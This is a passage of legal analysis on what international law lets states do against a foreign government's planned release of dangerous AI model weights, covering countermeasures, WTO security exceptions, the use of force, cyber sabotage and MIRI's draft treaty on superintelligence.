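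The enforcer would rather act before the weights are published, but at that point there may be no wrongful act to respond to. The ICJ considered a similar problem in a 1997 dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. Czechoslovakia had built a structure to divert the river and later put it into operation. The court held that the diversion was unlawful but the construction was not, because preparing a wrongful act is different from committing it. By that reasoning, posting a countdown to a release on Hugging Face breaks no rule, even if the release would. The Tallinn Manual also rejects anticipatory countermeasures.

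Supporters can answer that some duties apply before any harm occurs. States must assess the risk of industrial projects that may seriously harm their neighbours, and a state that refuses is already in breach. If a similar duty applied to AI, a state that let a firm publish an untested model would be in breach before the upload, and other states could use countermeasures to demand a test. This is the best argument for acting early, but no court has extended the duty to AI.

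Necessity can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if that was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, even if the other state did nothing wrong. In 1967, for example, Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian tanker outside British waters, to burn the oil leaking from it. An enforcer might plead necessity after secretly deleting a dangerous model, but it would have to show more than a possible danger and explain why asking for a delay would not have been enough. Most lawyers think necessity can't excuse a military attack on another state.

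A few obligations are owed to all states, so coalition members that a breach hasn't harmed can still complain of it, according to the humanitarian journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026). It is unsettled whether they may also take countermeasures. Estonia has argued that states may take them to help the victim of a cyberattack, while France has rejected the idea.

### Trade law and the security exceptions

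Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise to treat one another's goods equally and generally not to ban imports or exports. A chip embargo against another member therefore needs an exception. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, including when the action relates to trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military, or is taken during a war or other emergency in international relations. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) has a similar exception that could cover restrictions on hosted models.

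The United States has long argued that each government alone decides when these exceptions apply. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019 in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, a case about Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. The panel ruled for Russia, but it decided for itself that an emergency existed. It let Russia define its own essential security interests in good faith and required only a plausible connection between those interests and the restrictions.

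Later panels applied a similar test.

| Dispute | What the respondent relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia – intellectual property (2020) | Its break with Qatar | An emergency existed, but it did not plausibly explain the failure to prosecute a broadcasting pirate |
| United States – steel and aluminium (2022) | Excess steel and aluminium production worldwide | Not an emergency in international relations |
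| United States – Hong Kong origin labels (2022) | China's treatment of Hong Kong | Not serious enough to be an emergency |

Under these rulings, an enforcer could defend chip controls more easily by citing China's military than by citing a release, because a commercial developer's announcement is not in itself a crisis between states, however worrying the model. An enforcer with good evidence about biological weapons might have a stronger case under the ordinary exceptions for protecting human life, but those don't allow arbitrary discrimination. The United States lost part of a 2005 case over online gambling because it had not shown that its ban applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. A rule against hosting any model that fails a safety test would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on Chinese models.

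China began a WTO dispute over American chip controls in December 2022, but it does not appear to have gone beyond consultations. Even a ruling might not change much. The WTO's appeals body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it, as the United States did after the steel and Hong Kong cases. China's threat to restrict gallium exports probably restrains Washington more than a WTO complaint does.

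### Force and cyber operations

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The two main exceptions are authorisation by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Force must also be necessary and proportionate, and customary law forbids using it to retaliate or punish, as explained in *Internet Attacks*, a paper on rules of engagement. A state therefore can't lawfully bomb a releaser to punish it for a model that is already public.

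A release is also very unlikely to count as an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that supplying weapons to rebels in another country was not an armed attack by the supplier, though it could break other rules. A state that lets a company publish a general-purpose tool does much less. If a terrorist used the model in an attack, the victim state might have a right to defend itself against the terrorist, but not usually against the state where the developer was based.

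Many governments accept that a state may strike first against an imminent attack. The traditional test comes from an 1837 dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters. The need for self-defence must be so urgent that it leaves no time for deliberation. Some American and British officials instead ask whether the state would be acting at its last chance to stop an attack. If a dangerous model is due for release in ten days, those days might well be the last chance to stop it from spreading. But the attack itself must be imminent, and before the release there may be no one planning an attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, where the feared attack was also remote.

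Cyber operations are harder to classify. The Tallinn Manual counts one as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of conventional force. According to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, most cyber sabotage of a rival's AI would fall below that threshold, and no state has publicly called even Stuxnet a use of force. Some of the experts who wrote the manual thought Stuxnet might have been an armed attack because it broke centrifuges. An operation that wrecked a data centre's processors would therefore carry a greater legal risk than one that deleted files.

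Sabotage below the threshold can still be unlawful. International law forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other may decide freely, which probably include whether to allow software to be published. Deleting weights to overrule a government's decision to publish them looks like such coercion, though the case is less clear if the decision is a private firm's to make. Governments also disagree about whether a cyber operation can be unlawful simply because it violates sovereignty. France regards an intrusion that has effects on its territory as a violation, while Britain has denied since 2018 that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations. An enforcer might therefore consider its operation lawful while the target considers it grounds for countermeasures.

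These limits still apply when the other state broke the law first. After mines exploded in the Corfu Channel, the Royal Navy swept Albanian waters for mines without permission. Albania had broken the law, but the ICJ held that the sweep violated its sovereignty.

### What a treaty or a Security Council resolution would change

The Security Council can act against a threat to peace before any armed attack has occurred. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it could impose sanctions, authorise force or order states to block the release of certain models. Its binding decisions override other treaties, and GATT separately exempts measures that carry them out. The council can act quickly, as it did in 1990 when it imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait. But the United States and China can each veto such a resolution, so the council could hardly act against a release that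 either wanted to protect.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. The most detailed draft on enforcement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times that many operations.

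Article XII of the draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a member must first try milder measures such as sanctions. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly state its purpose and the conditions for stopping. Other members promise not to retaliate. A council that initially consists of the United States and China would review each action afterwards.

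The draft makes these powers easier to use by presuming that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. But it doesn't ban publishing weights. Scher and colleagues concede that it isn't feasible to stop people from using weights that are already public, so the draft limits large-scale retraining of existing models instead. It also forbids publishing prohibited research, so a developer might break the rules by publishing a technical report that explains how it trained its model.

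Under the draft agreement, members would sell AI chips to non-members only in exceptional cases. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop non-members from renting chips or using hosted models. Trade law might complicate some of these measures, but others would be retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. Article XII also allows attacks on non-members, and even on states that have withdrawn. The draft justifies these attacks as self-defence that may need to be pre-emptive.

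That justification is weak under current law. Members of a treaty can agree in advance not to treat an attack on their own data centres as aggression. The African Union's founding treaty is a partial precedent because it lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. But a non-member has not consented, so it keeps its protection under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, and a treaty among other states can't widen the Charter's exceptions. If the United States and China agreed, the Security Council could authorise enforcement unless Britain, France or Russia vetoed it.

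### A release in ten days

Suppose a government announces that its national laboratory will publish a model's weights in ten days. The laboratory trained the model this year with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and foreign tests suggest it could help someone make a dangerous virus. The table compares current law with the rules that would apply under MIRI's draft if it had been in force when training began.

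| Measure before publication | Today | Draft treaty, state is a member | Draft treaty, state is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa bans, expelling diplomats, ending voluntary aid | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Banning chip exports | Lawful only under a trade exception | Lawful if the treaty's council calls for it | As today, though members must normally refuse sales |
| Suspending an aviation treaty | Probably unlawful, because there is no clear prior wrong | Lawful if proportionate, because the training broke the treaty | As today |
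| Deleting the weights through a cyber operation | Probably unlawful, with a possible plea of necessity | Arguably allowed as a last resort | Allowed by the draft, but legally as today |
| Bombing the data centre | Unlawful | Hard to justify as necessary, because training is over | Unlawful without Security Council approval |

Today the enforcer should start with a private request for testing and a delay, backed by a threat of retorsion. It could also ask the Security Council to meet, although the releasing state or an ally might have a veto.

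Under the draft, another member could raise a formal concern on the first day. The releasing state would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand an inspection, which the state would have to allow within 24 hours. That would leave about four days to decide what to do. The United States or China could block any decision that required the council's agreement.

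The draft would help the enforcer much less if the laboratory had finished training before the treaty took effect. The training would then have broken no rule, and publication would break one only if the model counted as superintelligence.

A treaty could instead require states to submit frontier models for testing 60 days before publication. A state that announced a release ten days away without having submitted the model would already be in breach. Other members could then take countermeasures to demand the missing test while the weights were still private.
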